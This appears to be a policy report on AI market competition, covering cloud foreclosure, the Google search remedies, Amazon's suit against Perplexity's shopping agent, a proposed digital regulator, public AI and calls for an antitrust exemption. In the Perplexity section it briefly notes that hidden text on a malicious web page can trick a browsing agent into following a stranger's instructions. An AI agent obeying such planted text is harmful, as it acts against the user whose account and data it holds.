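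Competition among models is strong. In November 2026 an Anthropic model overtook an OpenAI model to take the top score on an index of model ability kept by Epoch AI, a research group. By 17 November Epoch had reported that a newer OpenAI model roughly tied it. Microsoft now competes with OpenAI as well as investing in it. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft's release of its own frontier models.

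Open-weight models add to the pressure. The best of them trail the strongest closed models by some months. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For many products, a model a few months behind is good enough, which limits what closed developers can charge. García and Rose could point to only one such open-weight model in 2023, so their workaround has held up well. It works less well for companies whose customers want the best model.

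Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together accounted for 63% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. That figure covers cloud spending in general, and specialists such as CoreWeave may count for more in AI computing. García's talk of "monopoly" doesn't fit these shares very well, because three large sellers can compete hard with one another. But a developer that falls out with one hyperscaler has few others of that size to turn to.

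The two leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both grew with funding from hyperscalers. Barnett can cite them as entrants made possible by the partnerships. Public Knowledge can reply that they had to give up equity, commit to cloud spending or share confidential information in return. Both points are true, and they explain how models can compete vigorously in a market where a few companies collect money from most of the competitors.

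Google is active at every stage of the supply chain, so it needs the least help from other companies. It can distribute its models through its search engine and office software. Yet Barnett cites figures that gave ChatGPT about 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025, against 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot and nearly 6% for Google's Gemini. This is strong evidence that a default position doesn't guarantee success, as Bergmayer observed about Microsoft's browser and Chrome. But the figures leave out the AI answers that Google shows in search, where its advantage is greatest, and Barnett himself says that Google has regained some ground by building Gemini into its other products.

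### What would show foreclosure

Public Knowledge's 2023 example has only partly come true. Hyperscalers took stakes in developers that needed compute, but there is no public evidence that any of them refused to sell compute to a developer that wouldn't give up equity. Neither a high cloud share nor a large investment is enough to show foreclosure.

Prices would be more informative. In the invented example, a cloud company sells its own model and also rents compute to a competitor with equally efficient software. Each has 100 million users. If the cloud company raises the competitor's running cost from $24 to $36 per user, the competitor's total cost per user rises from $34 to $46, while the cloud company's stays at $34. The competitor might then lose customers to a model that is no better than its own.

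An investigator would therefore compare what hyperscalers charge their partners with what they charge independent developers for orders of similar size and length. The FTC's staff found that some partners' discounts were much bigger than certain advertised ones, but they didn't collect the discounts that other large customers negotiate in private. Bigger discounts for bigger orders are normal, but it would be a warning sign if a hyperscaler charged a developer more for competing with its own model or one it has invested in.

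Waiting times need the same comparison, because everyone has to queue when chips are scarce. It would be suspicious if independent developers waited while the cloud company had spare capacity, or if the company repeatedly moved its partners to the front of the queue without a commercial reason. The investigator would also have to find out whether the developers could have gone elsewhere. If Oracle or CoreWeave offered them similar capacity at a similar price, one hyperscaler's refusal would do little harm. If they had no such offer and had to delay or abandon a model, Public Knowledge would have the example that its papers lack.

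## What Public Knowledge would do about it, and the objections

Antitrust enforcers would need evidence of that kind to win a foreclosure case over cloud computing. They had such evidence in the Google search case, and they won. That case is therefore the best guide to what a US court will do to a large technology company after finding a violation, and the remedy disappointed Public Knowledge. The group wants more antitrust enforcement, but it also supports interoperability rules, a new regulator and public investment in AI, none of which requires proof of a violation.

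### Antitrust enforcement and the Google search case

In August 2024 Judge Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default, which kept rivals away from users. Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025. Public Knowledge's *Google Search Remedies*, an unsigned post from that week, compared them with what the group had wanted.

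| | What Public Knowledge wanted | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Android | Google sells both | Google keeps both |
| Default deals | A complete ban, including on payments | No exclusive deals, but Google may still pay to be the default, under one-year contracts |
| Search data | Rivals get continuing access to real-time data | Rivals get a one-time snapshot of Google's search index |
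| Oversight | A technical committee with full audit powers | A narrower committee that monitors compliance for six years |

The order also bars Google from making phone makers install Gemini, its AI assistant, as a condition of getting its app store, and from punishing them for offering a rival assistant. According to FGS Global's *Antitrust Alert*, Mehta wrote that Google must not use the "same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI that it used for search. Public Knowledge welcomed the limits on exclusive deals.

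Generative AI also helps explain why Mehta was cautious. By the time he ruled, many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have asked Google, and DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) describes this new competition as a key factor in the remedies. He refused to make Google sell Chrome on narrower legal grounds, because he thought the government had not tied Google's market power closely enough to its illegal conduct or shown that milder remedies would fail. He also expected separating Chrome from Google to be "incredibly messy and highly risky."

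His own findings give some reason to doubt that AI will open up search. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough* notes that Microsoft added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop computers, yet no new distributor made Bing its default. It also argues that one-year contracts will change little, because no other company can outbid Google. ChatGPT did win most of the US chatbot market without Google's default deals, so AI may be taking some questions away from Google without weakening Google's dominance of conventional search.

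Defenders of the ruling say a remedy has to fit the violation. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, stresses how often Mehta found the government's proposals unrelated to Google's illegal conduct. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, agrees that Mehta was right to refuse a breakup. Public Knowledge replies that Chrome and Android send people to Google Search, so they helped make the default deals so powerful. It also objects to Mehta's reason for allowing the payments, which was that a ban would hurt the companies that receive them. Apple and Samsung hardly need the money, though Mozilla may.

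Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts more of the blame on the government. In an interview, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), he says enforcers concentrated on proving the violation and did not bring enough engineers to answer Google's claims that its systems were too hard to separate. If he is right, better preparation could produce stronger remedies under existing law.

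Both sides have appealed. The states want the appeals court to ban payments for default status, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

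Google and enforcers are still arguing about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding more than Mehta intended. Public Knowledge predicted something like this in 2025, when it warned that the technical committee could not act by itself and that disputes would end up back in court. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) recounts that a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business after finding that it too was an illegal monopoly. No statement by Bergmayer about either ruling has surfaced.

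### Interoperability and Amazon v. Perplexity

In AI, interoperability can mean at least three things:

- A user moves chat history and saved preferences from one assistant to another, and doesn't have to start again.
- A developer moves its models and data from one cloud to another without high fees or months of rewriting.
- A user's AI agent logs in to another company's website and does something there, such as buying a pair of shoes.

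Public Knowledge's most detailed interoperability rules are still in Bergmayer's app-store paper. The group has been more general about AI. It says on its Trustworthy AI page that people should be able to control the AI systems they use, and García has asked the government to support open APIs. Moving data and switching clouds mostly require a company to let its own customers leave. Agent access is harder because a website has to deal with software from a company it may have no agreement with and may compete against.

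Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about agent access. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly.

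Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts in breach of Amazon's terms of service and without identifying itself as an AI agent. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She reasoned that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'.

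On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. It held that the person using the Assistant, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. On 10 September the court refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to Chesney's court, and for now the Assistant can keep shopping.

The ruling is a limited win for interoperability. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that Amazon may still be able to sue for breach of its terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts Amazon directly. And the ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents make interoperability almost unavoidable,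 because they can use a site's ordinary pages even if its owner offers no API. But Amazon had already tried to block Comet by technical means, and a start-up can't build a business on access it may lose at any time.

Public Knowledge did not sign either of the two main briefs that digital-rights groups filed in support of Perplexity. One came from EFF, Mozilla and three other organisations, and the other from the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* that large US news publishers backed Amazon because they want to be able to block unauthorised agents from their own content.

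Agents carry real risks, though the appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing on the evidence so far. Hidden text on a malicious web page can trick an agent into following a stranger's instructions. Perplexity's servers also receive screenshots of shopping accounts, which can show addresses and past orders. In their 2023 comments to the White House, García, Rose and their colleagues called for a federal privacy law to limit the personal data companies collect. Such a law would help with the screenshots but not with the hidden instructions.

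Websites could at least find out whose agent is visiting. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes Web Bot Auth, a system in which the operator signs each request with a private cryptographic key and the website checks the signature against a public registry. This resembles Bergmayer's signing rule for sideloaded apps and fits Public Knowledge's proposal that crawlers identify themselves.

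But a signature shows who runs an agent, not whether the agent is safe, and it makes a competitor's agent easier to block. An identification rule would therefore need a second rule allowing a dominant site to refuse an agent for security reasons, but not because the agent competes with the site. Somebody would have to judge the site's real reason for refusing, and Public Knowledge would give that kind of job to a regulator.

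### A new digital regulator

Public Knowledge developed this idea from two earlier proposals. Feld's 2019 book argued for an agency to regulate digital platforms. Ryan Clough's 2018 paper for Public Knowledge, *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*, proposed a central AI authority to help existing agencies, build technical expertise inside government and find gaps in the law. García, Rose and their colleagues took up Clough's plan in 2023. They wanted existing agencies to keep handling AI in their own fields, and Congress to either create an AI regulator or greatly expand an existing agency's powers. Public Knowledge now wants a single new digital regulator that would work alongside agencies such as the FCC.

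After the Google ruling, Public Knowledge said this regulator should monitor gatekeepers, update the rules as technology changes and prevent abuses before they take hold. The regulator might, for example, enforce non-discrimination rules like those in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill aimed at the largest platforms. The 2023 comments called for such rules because a chatbot's owner could favour its own products if people start asking chatbots what to buy.

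One argument for a regulator is that it could act faster than the courts. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and six years later the parties are still fighting over the remedies. Another argument is that a regulator would have more expertise than a judge. Mehta cited the need for humility about where AI was heading when he rejected several AI-related remedies. But regulators can also be slow, and their rules can be unstable. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

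Critics also worry that the largest companies would shape the rules, which economists call regulatory capture. García, Rose and their colleagues wrote in 2023 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would welcome a federal AI regulator. They offered this as a point in its favour, but a sceptic could just as easily take it as a warning of capture. Rules also cost money to follow, and much of that cost is fixed. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $20.

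Public Knowledge can answer the objection about cost by applying the strictest rules only to gatekeepers, as its platform proposals do. Small companies would pay little or nothing. But the regulator would have to decide which AI companies are gatekeepers, which is much harder than it was for phones. A size threshold also wouldn't prevent capture, because the few companies above it would have the most reason to lobby the agency.

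The agencies that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would have a different purpose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three such proposals, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Such a regulator could approve a model as safe even if its owner was shutting out competitors. It could also make it harder for start-ups to enter the market, if they had to wait and pay for approval before selling anything.

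### Public AI and open models

García's March 2025 plan for Public AI has three parts:

- **Compute:** federal agencies, universities and national laboratories would run computing centres, and schools and libraries might host smaller ones. García supports the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing and data, but he wants pilot schemes for small businesses and individuals as well.
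- **Data:** the Library of Congress and other institutions would prepare datasets that anyone could use for training.
- **Models:** national laboratories, universities and agencies would develop their own models and could release them openly, so that the government would depend less on private suppliers.

He compares this to rural electrification and the interstate highways, which in his view helped businesses of every size without picking winners. The 2023 comments call a publicly run model a "public option" and suggest it would also give people an independent way to check how private models handle political subjects. A government that runs a model could interfere with its political answers too, so the comments say a "democratically accountable entity" should govern it.

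García gives no budget, and public funding seems unlikely to match private spending. The NAIRR task force estimated in 2023 that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is less than a fifth of what Microsoft put into OpenAI, and about 1% of what OpenAI promised in October 2025 to spend on Azure. A programme of that size could not keep training models that match the best private ones.

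Public compute could still be useful, because a few billion dollars would let universities adapt many open-weight models. It would help most with research and with uses that companies neglect because there is little profit in them. It would do much less for a start-up that wants to challenge OpenAI, and it wouldn't stop a hyperscaler from mistreating that start-up. Some of the money would also go to dominant suppliers, since public data centres need chips.

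The plan therefore depends heavily on companies continuing to release good open models. García would encourage them with grants, tax breaks and public recognition. He accepts partial openness, such as publishing a model's weights without its training data, as better than none. The usual objection is that people could misuse a dangerous model, and its developer can't recall it once they have downloaded it. García argues that openness makes AI safer because outside researchers can find flaws. That is a good answer for accidental flaws, but it doesn't address people who want a model because it can help them attack computer systems.

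### The AI companies' request for antitrust relief

In September 2026 AI companies began asking for a change to competition law that Public Knowledge had not proposed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Without the exemption, an agreement between rivals to delay new products could break antitrust law even if their motive was safety. Subscribers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had already made such an agreement, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

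Ferguson, by then chairman of the FTC, responded within days. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. But a top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Neither Bergmayer nor Public Knowledge appears to have taken a public position.

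Ferguson's argument depends on the two requests being made together. If the leading companies slowed down and nobody else had to, outsiders would have a chance to catch up, so the slowdown would do little to protect incumbents. Regulation that also held back the outsiders would remove that chance. Even without such regulation, a slowdown could hurt customers, because the companies could go on charging for older models with less pressure to improve them.

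Independent critics also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", though they set out a way to structure safety talks. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One of them doubted that the law lets enforcers weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

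Several of the experts preferred an existing procedure, the business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it intends to challenge the plan. AI companies could use this to ask about one specific agreement, such as a shared safety test, without getting permission to coordinate more widely.

Some senators have tried a narrow exemption instead. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured one in the annual defence bill. A July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that work together on AI security. The threats it lists include stealing a model's weights and distillation, which here means systematically querying a model to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty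 and AI Security Collaboration* argues that US companies need to cooperate against distillation because it helps Chinese developers keep up. But distillation is also a cheap way for a small company to build a competing model, so an exemption for joint action against it could let the largest developers shut out a new rival together.
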